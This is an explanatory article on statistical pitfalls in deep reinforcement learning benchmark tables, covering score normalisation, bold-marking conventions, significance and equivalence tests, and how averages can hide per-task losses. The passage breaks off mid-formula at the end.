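# Selective reporting and overstated improvement claims in deep reinforcement learning benchmark tables

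## How does a benchmark table become a claim of improvement?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks. Researchers measure progress mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of video games and simulated robots. They train a new algorithm and several older ones on the same collection and compare the scores. They usually present the comparison in a table, with the best number in each row in bold, and write in the abstract that the new method improves on earlier work. Later re-evaluations have reversed some of these rankings.

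### Agents, returns and runs

The agent is the program that acts, and the task (many papers say "environment") is the game or control problem it faces. At every step the agent observes the state of the task, picks an action and receives a reward. Its policy is its rule for picking actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode, such as a game of Breakout. The numbers in a benchmark table are nearly always averages of returns.

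*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an agent to one rat in a maze, and an algorithm with all its settings fixed to a subspecies of rat, whose members are similar but not identical. A biologist who wants to know how quickly the subspecies learns mazes tests more than one rat. In the same way, one complete training of an algorithm on a task, called a run, produces one agent and one score, and the next run's score will be different.

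Patterson and colleagues trace the difference to two causes, which they liken to nature and nurture. The neural network usually starts from random weights, so two agents differ before either has seen any data. Each agent then generates its own training data by acting. A lucky early move leads one agent into situations that the other never meets, and what it learns there shapes what it does next. Even when Patterson and colleagues trained 30 agents with one simple algorithm on a small maze, the best and worst performed very differently.

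The random choices in a run come from a random number generator, and the seed is the number that starts it, so papers say "five seeds" when they mean five runs. But runs with the same seed may still give different results, because graphics processors and machine learning software add randomness of their own, as Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They also report that 3 to 10 runs per task are usual in the field, a small sample for scores that vary this much. Researchers do so few because five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time.

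### The benchmark suites

A few benchmark suites recur throughout the literature. The oldest in wide use has agents play Atari 2600 games. In its standard form, an agent trains on each game for 200 million screen frames, which *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) estimates is about 38 hours of play. Castro also notes a general sense that the suite is saturated, because gains have become hard to obtain. Researchers still use it. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports results at 200 million frames on ten games, with five runs per game for most methods. Atari 100k is a shorter version that tests how much an algorithm can learn from little experience. It allows 100,000 agent steps, or about two hours of play, on each of 26 games.

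The MuJoCo locomotion tasks are named after a physics simulator. The agent controls the joints of a simulated body, such as the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d or the HalfCheetah, and earns reward for moving forward. The DeepMind Control Suite is a broader set of simulated control problems. In Procgen, a program generates the levels of 16 video games, so researchers can test an agent on levels it has never played.

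Unlike all of these, *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, where the algorithm learns only from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour. Researchers use the simulator only to test the result. The tasks include AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must cross a maze and receives a reward only at the goal. A row label such as "hopper-medium-replay" gives both the body and the source of the recordings. "Medium" data come from a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" data are everything that policy experienced on its way to that level, and "medium-expert" data mix half-trained and expert behaviour. Several rows of a D4RL table therefore often share a simulator. The nine MuJoCo rows that many papers print use only three simulated bodies.

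### Putting scores on one scale

Raw returns from different tasks cannot sensibly go into one average. In Alien a random player scores 227.8 points and a professional human 7,127.7. In Breakout the same two reference scores are 1.7 and 30.5, according to the list in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). Researchers therefore rescale each score:

normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

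On the normalised scale, a random player gets 0 and the human gets 1. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) introduced an agent named DIAMOND and compared it with a rival, STORM, on Atari 100k. In the game Alien, DIAMOND scored 744.1, so its normalised score is (744.1 − 227.8) / (7,127.7 − 227.8) = 516.3 / 6,899.9, or about 0.07. STORM scored 983.6, which comes to 0.11. Both play Alien far below human level. Three more points in Breakout raise the normalised score by 0.10, the same amount as about 720 more points in Alien.

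D4RL uses the same formula with an expert in place of the human and multiplies the result by 100. For the MuJoCo tasks, the expert is itself a trained agent. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the reference returns for HalfCheetah as −280.18 and 12,135.0, so a normalised score of 67.8 corresponds to a raw return of roughly 8,140. In AntMaze, where an attempt either reaches the goal or fails, the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

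### A typical table, taken apart

Zhou, Luo and Huang (2026), in *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation*, propose an offline method, CQ2L. It extends an older algorithm, CQL, by asking an oracle which of two actions is better. Their main table has 15 rows, one per D4RL dataset, and eight columns, one per method. At five runs per entry it stands for 600 training runs. Some of its rows and columns look like this, with the highest mean in each row in bold:

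| Dataset | IQL | CQL | CPI | CQ2L (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 48.1 ± 0.3 | 47.0 ± 0.2 | 64.4 ± 1.3 | **67.8 ± 0.6** |
| hopper-medium | 66.7 ± 4.4 | 65.3 ± 3.3 | **98.5 ± 3.0** | 90.2 ± 6.1 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 89.6 ± 11.9 | 92.4 ± 9.5 | 101.7 ± 1.6 | **101.8 ± 0.6** |
| Average of nine MuJoCo rows | 79.4 | 79.1 | 89.9 | **91.4** |
| antmaze-umaze-diverse | 52.2 ± 6.4 | 27.8 ± 10.5 | **88.6 ± 5.7** | 62.8 ± 9.4 |
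| antmaze-large-diverse | 20.8 ± 6.1 | 22.5 ± 14.0 | 45.2 ± 6.9 | **73.2 ± 3.4** |
| Average of six AntMaze rows | 51.8 | 49.0 | 69.3 | **75.8** |

The older methods in the columns are the baselines. The number before the ± is the mean over the five runs, and the number after it is, in this table, the standard deviation, which measures how widely the runs scatter around that mean.

Other papers use the ± sign for other quantities. *DPDP* (2026) reports the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the mean and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. The 6.1 beside CQ2L's hopper-medium score would be 2.7 as a standard error, with no change in the data. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) also reports standard errors, but computes them over 500 test episodes, so they can be small even when a new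 training run would score quite differently. *NASDAQ* (2026) instead gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets for the methods run for that paper, so the new agent's score in Alien appears as 1183 [951, 1480]. A reader who compares the ± columns of two papers without checking the captions may be comparing different quantities.

Benchmark tables usually bold the highest mean in each row, however small its lead. On hopper-medium-replay, this convention puts 101.8 in bold but not 101.7.

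The average rows matter most for the claim of improvement, because an abstract has room for one or two numbers, not fifteen. They are also point estimates, single numbers given without their uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues print no ± beside their averages, and the caption in *DPDP* states that its averages carry no standard errors. The kind of average can matter as well. *Diffusion for World Modeling* reports that DIAMOND leads STORM by 1.459 to 1.266 on mean normalised score but only matches it on the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores.

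Zhou and colleagues write in their abstract that CQ2L "achieves superior or competitive performance across various tasks". It has the highest mean on 11 of the 15 rows and the highest average in both groups, but trails on the other four rows, by as much as 26 points on antmaze-umaze-diverse. Readers must judge for themselves whether "competitive" covers a gap that large.

Papers describe similar tables in quite different terms. *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a D4RL table with three runs per entry for its own method. It reports that the method is best on four of six tasks and leads the nearest rival by 15.7 points in summed score, and it limits the conclusion to "this D4RL protocol". *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Ton et al., 2026) calls its method "state-of-the-art" on D4RL as a whole.

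### How common the pattern is

In *Position*, a paper on the limits of benchmarking, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) say the field's standard protocol is to propose a new algorithm, describe it, and demonstrate its superiority on benchmark problems. To see how widely researchers follow this protocol, they searched the proceedings of NeurIPS 2022, one of the largest machine learning conferences, for papers with "reinforcement learning" in the title or keywords. They found 188 and excluded those whose main contribution was theory, leaving 144.

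Of these 144 papers, 131 (91%) contained benchmarking, meaning a comparison of at least two methods on one or more tasks. Some of the same papers also contained other kinds of experiment. Ablations, in which researchers vary or remove parts of a method to see what changes, appeared in 73. Only 51 (35%) contained what Jordan and colleagues call scientific testing, experiments that aim to find out how an algorithm works. The survey covers one conference in one year, but it gives a fair idea of how heavily papers rely on benchmark tables. Most of the surveyed papers included no scientific testing, and a benchmark score can show that an algorithm did well without showing why.

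Oh (2026), in *Position*, a paper on state-of-the-art claims in machine learning generally, searched the abstracts of accepted papers at six large AI conferences for "state of the art" and its variants. In 2025, these phrases appeared in 19.7% of abstracts at ACL (language processing), 23.4% at ICML, 24.4% at ICLR, 27.7% at NeurIPS, 36.4% at AAAI and 41.2% at CVPR (computer vision). Oh's counts add up to 5,974 of 20,610 abstracts, or 29%, compared with 2,863 of 8,576, or 33%, in 2021. The share of abstracts making the claim fell slightly, while their number roughly doubled.

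These figures are rough, and they cover all of AI without counting reinforcement learning separately. Oh notes that the search misses equivalent wording such as "achieves the best performance". It presumably also counts abstracts that mention the state of the art only to describe earlier work. And it counts a claim limited to one benchmark the same as a claim without limits. For example, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) claims state-of-the-art performance on one named benchmark, the game Crafter.

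### Two separate faults

Two things can go wrong between the training runs and the claim in the abstract. The first is selective reporting, which means choosing which tasks, runs, checkpoints (saved stages of training) or metrics to report after seeing the results. If a group trains on twelve games and reports only the eight on which its method did well, readers will overestimate the method even if the paper describes those eight results accurately.

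An overstated claim is a statement of superiority that goes further than the reported numbers support. A higher mean establishes only a better average, but Oh writes that readers may reasonably expect "state-of-the-art" to also mean a lead of meaningful size, wins on most tasks, and a ranking that survives small changes to the benchmark.

Selective reporting and overstated claims can occur separately. Zhou and colleagues print all 15 rows, including the ones where their method loses, and nothing in their paper suggests selection. They also add a second table in which the baselines got 250,000 extra steps of practice in the simulator, because their own method had received extra information from the oracle. Yet their conclusion states that the method "consistently outperforms or matches" those baselines. On antmaze-medium-diverse it scores 72.2, against 84.0 for CQL and 87.0 for another baseline,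 SPOT. The entry for CQ2L has a standard deviation of 11.8, so the true gap could be smaller, but the table does not support "consistently". Any reader can find an overstated claim like this by comparing it with the table. Selective reporting is much harder to detect, because the evidence for it is missing from the paper.

Neither fault requires bad intent. A researcher who looks for bugs only after a disappointing score is already selecting results, perhaps without noticing. Patterson and colleagues suggest that much of the poor experimental practice in reinforcement learning could come from people who brought habits from other fields, where those habits work. Oh puts more weight on incentives. Reviewers routinely ask for comparisons with the state of the art, authors who hedge their conclusions are at a disadvantage, and conferences do not penalise claims that go beyond their evidence.

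## What does a bold number say about wins, ties and losses?

Readers who check a claim against its table usually start by counting bold entries. That count depends on the paper's bold rule, its convention for choosing which entries to bold. Papers in the same field use different rules, so the same data can produce different counts. On a given task, a new method wins if a stated statistical test shows that it is better than the baseline, loses if the test shows that it is worse, and ties if the test shows neither. None of the common bold rules marks exactly these three outcomes.

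### The rules in use

The simplest rule is to bold only the highest mean, as Zhou and colleagues' table does. *Simulus* (2025), a paper on game-playing agents, applies this rule to Atari 100k with five runs per entry. In Alien, STORM's 983.6 is bold and DreamerV3's 959.4 is not, though the gap is only about 0.004 on the human-normalised scale. The table gives no measure of spread, so a reader cannot tell whether five new runs would reverse the order.

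*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) gives the half-width of a 95% confidence interval for every Atari entry but still bolds only the best point estimate. In its Alien row, CQL scores 1.210 ± 0.173 and behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, scores 1.201 ± 0.120. At most one of them can be bold, even though their intervals overlap. Bolding the best score also doesn't show whether that score is good. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bolds the best entry in each row, and in one robot-manipulation row every method scores 0, so the bold numbers there are zeros.

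A second rule, common in recent offline reinforcement learning, bolds every mean that reaches at least 95% of the best mean in the row. *Preserve Support, Not Correspondence* (2026) and *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) both state it in their captions. It suits claims like the one in *Flow Q-Learning* (2025), whose method reaches "the best or near-best performance" on most of 73 tasks. However, the margin it allows shrinks as the best mean falls. On one cube-stacking task in *Retimed Bellman Flows*, the best mean is 97 and the cut-off 92.15, so a rival five points behind, at 92 ± 5, barely misses. On another, the best mean is 30 and the cut-off 28.5, so the paper's own method, also five points behind at 25 ± 6, misses by a wide margin.

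The rule also depends on where the scale's zero is. Adding 100 to every score in the second row turns 25 into 125, which is above 95% of 130. A percentage of the best score is easier to interpret for success rates, where zero means that every attempt failed, than for returns.

Some readers and authors instead treat two entries as tied when their error bars overlap. This takes the spread into account, but the result depends on which quantity the ± represents.

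The last rule uses a significance test. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) highlights every method whose average is not significantly different from the best. This rule comes closest to the definitions of win and tie above, but noisier runs make differences harder to show, so more entries end up in bold.

### An invented table, worked through

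In the following invented example, a new method A and a baseline B each have five runs on six tasks. The entries are means with standard deviations in brackets, and bold marks the higher mean.

| Task | A (new) | B (baseline) | Difference | Welch's t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **82 (6)** | 60 (7) | +22 | 5.3 | win |
| 2 | **71 (12)** | 68 (10) | +3 | 0.4 | tie |
| 3 | **55 (15)** | 49 (14) | +6 | 0.7 | tie |
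| 4 | **90 (4)** | 88 (5) | +2 | 0.7 | tie |
| 5 | 40 (8) | **58 (9)** | −18 | −3.3 | loss |
| 6 | **64 (11)** | 61 (13) | +3 | 0.4 | tie |

A takes five of the six bold entries, and an abstract could truthfully report "the best score on five of six tasks".

The t column comes from Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming that both methods scatter equally. *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* (2026) writes the formula out for five runs per method:

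t = (mean of A − mean of B) / √(SD_A²/5 + SD_B²/5)

The denominator is the standard error of the difference. On task 1 it is √(36/5 + 49/5) = √17, or about 4.1, so t = 22/√17 ≈ 5.3. A second formula gives the degrees of freedom, which determine how large t must be to count as significant. They are nearly 8 on every task, so at the usual 5% level t must be above about 2.3 or below about −2.3. Two equally good methods would produce a t that extreme in about one test in twenty.

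Task 1 is the only win, task 5 is a loss, and the other four are ties. The summaries "five of six" and "one win, four ties, one loss" describe the same thirty runs of each method.

Under each of the last four bold rules, an entry is bold if it is the best in its row or counts as tied with the best.

| Rule | Bold entries for A | Bold entries for B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 5 | 1 |
| At least 95% of the best mean | 5 | 4 |
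| 95% confidence intervals overlap | 6 | 5 |
| Welch's test at the 5% level | 5 | 5 |
| Welch's test with a correction for six tests | 6 | 5 |

B's count goes from one to five while A's hardly changes, so a reader who counts only the new method's column misses most of the effect of the rule. On Task 5, the 95% intervals around the two means overlap, running from about 30 to 50 for A and from 47 to 69 for B, even though the difference is significant in the test. The bars don't overlap if they show standard deviations, which run from 32 to 48 for A and from 49 to 67 for B.

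### What a tie does not show

The four ties mean that the runs did not show a difference between A and B on these tasks. A and B may still differ, because small or noisy experiments often miss real differences.

To show that algorithms A and B perform equally well, researchers must choose the largest difference they would still consider negligible, then test whether the true difference lies within that margin. The standard procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST), one to rule out that A is worse than B by more than the margin and the other to rule out that A is better by more than the margin. This amounts to checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

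In the invented table, the leads on tasks 4 and 6 are similar, at two and three points. But the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +7 on task 4 and from −11 to +17 on task 6. With a margin of ten points, the data show that the methods are equivalent on task 4 but are inconclusive on task 6, as they are on tasks 2 and 3. With a margin of five points, the data don't show equivalence on any task. Researchers therefore need to set the margin before they see the scores, because otherwise they could choose one that gives the result they want.

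*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) compares constraint-aware methods, which respect limits on medical treatment during training, with projected IQL, an ordinary learner made to comply only after training. It uses an equivalence margin of 0.05 on a normalised score. In the pooled results, no constraint-aware method beat projected IQL, four were equivalent to it, and nine were significantly worse. A single method can be both equivalent and significantly worse, because it can be reliably worse by less than the margin.

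Without a formal margin, authors can still report how large an effect their data leave possible. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) studies language models that improve by reading a record of their earlier attempts, and tests whether the rewards in that record matter. It compares true rewards with random ones, and with a record of the attempts alone, on 40 tasks in each of three benchmarks. All six confidence intervals include zero. The paper says that the intervals allow a small positive effect, at most a small fraction of the total improvement over random sampling, rather than concluding that rewards have no effect. This bound is more useful to a reader than "no significant difference".

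### Counting bold entries under chance

If A and B were equally good on every task, each row's higher mean would be decided by a coin flip. Of the 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns across six tasks, six give A exactly five bold entries and one gives it all six, so A gets five or more with probability 7/64, or about 11%. On a suite of twelve tasks, eight or more bold entries sounds like a clear majority, but A would get that many by chance with probability 794/4,096, or about 19%.

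These figures assume that the rows are independent. When rows share a simulator, whatever favours a method on one Hopper row may also favour it on the next, which makes lopsided counts more likely than the coin-flip model predicts.

When a table compares more than two methods, the chance of getting a given bold count by luck depends on how many of them are close competitors. *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* compares six methods, including its own, which scores best on four of six D4RL tasks. If all six were equally good, a given method would lead on four or more tasks less than 1% of the time. But if one baseline were as good as the new method and the other four clearly worse, the chance would be 22/64, or 34%. Adding weak baselines therefore makes a bold count look more impressive but gives no more information about how the new method compares with the strongest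 baseline.

Oh uses a similar count as a diagnostic, the win rate, which is the share of tasks on which the method with the better average also has the better score, by any amount. Oh treats a comparison as fragile if the rate is 60% or lower. The invented method A passes with a win rate of 83%, although a test confirms only one of its five leads. The diagnostic is meant to catch claims that lack even a majority of tasks, not to confirm the rest, and with six tasks two equal methods would often pass it.

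### Many rows, many tests

Testing every row raises the chance of a false result somewhere in the table. If two methods are equally good on all six tasks, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false win or loss is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. With twelve tasks it is about 46%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With six tests, each must reach the 0.83% level, which raises the threshold for t in the invented table from 2.3 to about 3.5. Task 1 is still a win, with a t of 5.3, but the loss on task 5, with a t of −3.3, becomes a tie. The corrected summary is one win, five ties and no losses, even though the method trails by 18 points on one task.

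Holm's method is a less severe correction. It compares the smallest p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if the methods were equal) with 5% divided by six, the next with 5% divided by five, and so on until one fails. Here the loss on task 5 has a p-value of about 0.0104, above the 0.0100 threshold, so it isn't significant under Holm's method either. Correction makes false wins over the baseline less likely, but it can also hide the new method's real losses. Authors can apply a correction to their wins and still report the losses that were significant without it.

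*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method, GERS, that has a higher mean return than its baseline, BasePPO, on every task. None of those gains is significant after correction. GERS's advantage over another method, DR, on Hopper had p = 0.0159 before correction, but it is not significant afterward either.

The paper attributes this to the small number of trials, and counting the possible outcomes supports that explanation. It uses the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which depends only on the order of the scores. Five runs of one method and five of another can be interleaved in 252 ways. The most extreme result, with every run of one method above every run of the other, has a two-sided p-value of 2/252, or 0.0079. The Hopper value, 0.0159, is 4/252, which corresponds to one method winning 24 of the 25 possible pairings. With seven or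 more tests, a Bonferroni threshold drops below 0.0079, so every comparison based on five runs per method will be a tie, however large the gap.

Authors also have to decide which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026) compares its method with three kinds of baseline on ten tasks, with ten runs per method. It applies Holm's method separately to the ten comparisons with each baseline, not to all thirty at once, so the strictest threshold is 0.5% instead of 0.17%. Either grouping is defensible. The paper states its grouping and prints the raw p-values next to the corrected ones, so readers can apply the stricter correction themselves. Nearly all of its gains remain statistically significant after the paper's correction. One exception is MountainCarContinuous, where the older algorithm SAC stays slightly ahead.

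### Two published tables

*Drift Q-Learning* (Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues, 2026) proposes an offline method, DriftQL, and compares it with ten baselines over eight runs. According to the caption, bold marks values at or above 95% of the best, and ± is a standard deviation. The main table has 13 rows, each an average over a group of 5 to 12 tasks, and a table in the appendix gives results for the individual tasks.

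DriftQL has the highest mean, or ties for it, in seven of the 13 rows. It is bold in two more under the 95% rule. In one of these, a puzzle-solving group, DriftQL's mean is 27 and the baseline IDQL's is 29. Since 27 is only 93% of 29, DriftQL qualifies for bold only if the unrounded means are closer.

Four rows show what the rule does. The t values are calculated from the printed figures, assuming that the baselines also had eight runs. Houssaini and colleagues took the baseline scores from earlier papers where they could.

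| Task group | Best baseline | DriftQL | In bold | t for DriftQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| humanoidmaze-medium | IFQL 60 ± 1 | 62 ± 2 | both | 2.5 |
| humanoidmaze-large | IFQL 11 ± 2 | 5 ± 8 | IFQL only | −2.1 |
| cube-single | FQL 96 ± 1 | 94 ± 3 | both | −1.8 |
| cube-double | FQL 29 ± 2 | 25 ± 2 | FQL only | −4.0 |

The bolding rule and the t-test give the same results for the two cube groups, a tie on the first and a loss on the second, but different results for the mazes. In the medium maze, DriftQL shares the bold but probably has a small win, though rounding could account for it. In the large maze, DriftQL scores less than half as much as IFQL and gets no bold, but its runs vary so much that the test result is a tie. Its mean success rate is 5 with a standard deviation of 8. Because a success rate cannot be negative, this suggests that most runs scored close to zero and a few did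 much better, and a t-test is poorly suited to such skewed data.

The table's 95% rule is fair to the baselines because it bolds near-best results that a highest-mean rule would leave unbolded. The abstract's claim that DriftQL "consistently outperforms diffusion and flow methods" goes further than the table supports. Two flow methods lead DriftQL on some tasks, FQL on cube-double and IFQL on humanoidmaze-large. The discussion of results is more careful and calls DriftQL competitive across the suite, with its largest gains on the hardest tasks.

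*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) uses stars where other papers use bold. It studies five algorithms, including its own method EDGE, that can consult an existing controller, such as a hand-tuned regulator, while they learn. It compares them on four tasks with SAC, which learns without such a controller. Each entry is based on 100 runs, or 50 on one task. According to the caption, a star marks a significant difference from SAC in a two-sided Mann-Whitney (rank-sum) test, after Holm's correction over the five methods within each task.

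A star therefore means "different", but readers who are used to bold may take it to mean "better". Of the 20 entries, 17 have stars, and 14 of those are wins. The other three are losses, all on FourTank, a liquid-level control task where SAC scores 243.1 and the three methods score between 237.2 and 239.4. EDGE has three wins and a tie against SAC.

With 100 runs, the test also picks up very small gaps. On a simulated glass furnace, EDGE scores 5,416 and SAC 5,406. This 0.2% gain gets three stars, the same as a 13% gain on a running task. Readers have to look at the scores to judge whether a win matters. Berthelot and colleagues do this when they describe the two tasks with strong experts, FourTank and the furnace, as a negative result because no expert-guided method beats SAC there by more than about 1%. That description seems to understate the results in the table, where one method leads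 SAC by 3% on FourTank.

The stars don't show how the expert-guided methods rank against each other, because every test is against SAC. On the running task, EDGE scores 751.2 and the leading method scores 817.5, and both have three stars. Berthelot and colleagues present EDGE as a way to study design choices and explicitly do not claim state-of-the-art results, so they don't rely on a comparison between the expert-guided methods, which their table omits.

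*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) explains in the running text, but not in the table captions, that bold marks the highest mean and underlining the second highest. On antmaze-medium-diverse, the paper's method is in bold with a mean of 76.3 and a standard deviation of 13.5 over ten runs, and the runner-up has 74.7 ± 10.7. Welch's t for this difference is 0.3, which is not statistically significant.

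*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) proposes a method named PARS. The captions of its main results tables give the number of runs and the meaning of ±, but don't explain the bold type. In one AntMaze row, four methods' scores are bold (99.0, 99.4, 99.4 and 99.7), so bold evidently doesn't mark only the highest mean. The paper claims that PARS "outperforms all baselines" on all but two of the 21 datasets in that table, which is correct only if PARS's 99.7 counts as a win over the two scores of 99.4.

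## How can an average hide losses on individual tasks?

Unlike a count of bold entries, an average over tasks reflects the size of each gain and loss, so one large gain can outweigh several losses. In the offline table by Zhou and colleagues, the new method CQ2L averages 6.5 points more than its rival CPI across the six AntMaze tasks, but scores 25.8 points lower on one of them.

In the invented six-task table from the previous section, method A averages 67 and method B 64. A leads by 22 points on task 1, more than its four other leads combined. Without task 1, A averages 64.0 and B 64.8, so the order reverses. A's win on task 1 is real, but its higher overall average depends on that task.

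### Five summaries and what each leaves out

Suppose researchers train an algorithm N times on each of M tasks. Let x_mn be the normalised score of run n on task m, and x̄_m the average score over the runs on that task. Agarwal and colleagues discuss five ways to combine these scores into one number.

| Metric | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/M) Σ x̄_m | which tasks the points came from |
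| Median | middle value of x̄_1, …, x̄_M | the size of all task scores except the middle one or two |
| Interquartile mean (IQM) | mean of the middle half of all M × N run scores | the worst quarter and the best quarter of runs |
| Optimality gap | (1/MN) Σ max(γ − x_mn, 0) | everything above the target score γ |
| Probability of improvement | (1/M) Σ P(X_m > Y_m) | the size of every gain and loss |

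A lower optimality gap is better. The target γ is usually 1, which is human level on Atari. In the last row, P(X_m > Y_m) is the share of pairs in which algorithm X scores higher than algorithm Y on task m, where each pair has one run of each algorithm and ties count as half.

A few outlier tasks can dominate the mean. Agarwal and colleagues note that two Atari agents, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, have normalised scores above 50 on the game James Bond. On a suite of 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds 0.91 to the mean, nearly as much as human-level play on all 55 would.

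Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, introduced DreamerV2, which learns a model of each game and trains inside it. They attribute the outliers to the human reference: the professional tester played a few games poorly, including James Bond, so agents easily reach very high normalised scores there. One of their experiments shows how outliers can affect the mean. When they stopped reward signals from shaping the learned model, the mean fell from 11.33 to 6.18, but the median barely changed, from 1.64 to 1.68. Counting scores within 5% as ties, they found that the change helped on 15 games, hurt on 22 and made no difference on 18. A reader who saw only the mean would think the change had nearly halved performance across the suite.

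A high mean can also hide losses on individual games in Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lim, Sha and colleagues, 2025) lists the human-normalised score on each game, averaged over four well-known agents, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. The mean over all games is 1.10, but Boxing (6.35) and Krull (5.33) supply 41% of the total, and without them the mean is 0.70. On Seaquest the average is only 0.014. Earlier methods with a mean near 1.0 beat the human score on only 8 to 11 of the 26 games.

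Lim and colleagues also split the games into the 13 where those four agents did best and the 13 where they did worst. DIAMOND had the best overall mean (1.46) but the worst result of all the compared methods on the second group, where its average was 21 times lower than on the first.

The median limits the effect of outliers because it ignores the size of nearly every score. An agent tested on 55 games could drop to zero on the 27 games below its median score without changing the median. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* reports the interquartile mean (IQM) and the optimality gap rather than relying on means or medians alone.

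The IQM averages the middle half of all runs, which makes it steadier than the median, but it can hide failures too. On Atari 100k with five runs per game, there are 130 scores, and the IQM discards the lowest 32. An agent could lose all its points on its six worst games without changing its IQM. *SUN* (2026), a paper on exploration, reports that one version of its method ranks second on the IQM but fifth on the median for a measure of how much of each environment the agent covers. That version collapsed in some runs on the two hardest mazes. The median is calculated from task averages that include those runs, while the IQM discards them. AdaGoal, a weak but stable baseline, ranks higher on the median than on the IQM.

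Lim and colleagues object that the interquartile mean (IQM) removes whole tasks rather than chance outliers. Agarwal and colleagues partly anticipate this and suggest also reporting the mean of the worst 25% of runs, which they call Difficulty Progress. Jordan and colleagues instead use the plain mean, arguing that a summary should include the lower tail for readers who want an algorithm that works reliably on every problem. The choice depends on the claim being made, and a collapse on a few tasks matters if the claim is that a method is reliable or general.

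The optimality gap depends on the target chosen. In the invented table, using task means in place of individual runs, a target of 100 favors A, with a gap of 33 to B's 36. A target of 60 favors B, with a gap of 2.2 to A's 4.2, because A falls 20 points short on task 5. The lower target rewards reaching an acceptable level on every task, while the higher one also rewards pushing scores above that level.

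Probability of improvement is the measure least sensitive to the size of gains and losses. If the runs in the invented table follow normal distributions with the printed means and standard deviations, a run of A beats a run of B on a randomly chosen task about 57% of the time. If A lost task 5 by 180 points instead of 18, that probability would fall only to about 56%, while A's mean across tasks would fall from 67 to 40.

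Readers cannot work out the losses on individual tasks from a single metric. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports that its agent, MeanQ-BBF, has a 34% higher IQM on Atari 100k than an enlarged version of an existing agent, BBF. It also reports that MeanQ-BBF does better than the enlarged version on 19 of the 26 games and better than the original BBF on 15, which means the original did at least as well on the other 11.

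### Changing the scale can reverse the ranking

Researchers must decide how to rescale each task's scores before averaging them, and this decision can matter more than the choice between mean and median. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) compared four algorithms on four simulated-robot tasks. The first four rows below show the paper's mean returns, and the last three show averages computed from them.

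| | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | **5,037** | 3,888 | 1,254.5 | 3,043 |
| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,546 | **2,965** | 2,715 |
| Walker2d | 1,582 | 2,285 | **3,072** | 2,926 |
| Swimmer | 31 | 50 | **214** | 107 |
| Average of raw returns | 2,070.5 | 2,192.3 | 1,876.4 | **2,197.8** |
| Average after dividing by PPO's score | 0.77 | 0.87 | **1.14** | 1.00 |
| Average after dividing by TRPO's score | **1.31** | 1.23 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

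TRPO has the highest mean on three of the four tasks but the lowest raw average across them. PPO has the highest raw average without leading on any task. HalfCheetah determines the ranking by raw average because its returns are large and widely spread. DDPG leads TRPO there by 3,782.5, more than TRPO's leads over DDPG on the other three tasks combined. Swimmer has little effect on the average because its best and worst results differ by only 183 points.

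Dividing each score by a reference algorithm's score puts the tasks on a similar scale, but the ranking then depends on the reference. With PPO as the reference, the averages rank the algorithms TRPO, PPO, ACKTR, DDPG from best to worst. With TRPO as the reference, the order reverses. TRPO did badly on HalfCheetah, so dividing by its score there inflates the other algorithms' results. DDPG's becomes 4.0, which outweighs all its other normalized scores.

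Henderson and colleagues used five runs per entry, and their intervals are wide. DDPG's interval on HalfCheetah, for example, runs from 3,664 to 6,574. The table therefore doesn't establish which algorithm is best, but it shows how much a ranking can change when the same scores are put on a different scale.

Jordan and colleagues warn about this choice in general terms. Choosing one algorithm as the reference, they write, could unintentionally favour another in the final ranking. Their formula for an aggregate makes both choices explicit:

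y_i = Σ_j Σ_k q_jk · E[g_j(X_ij, k)]

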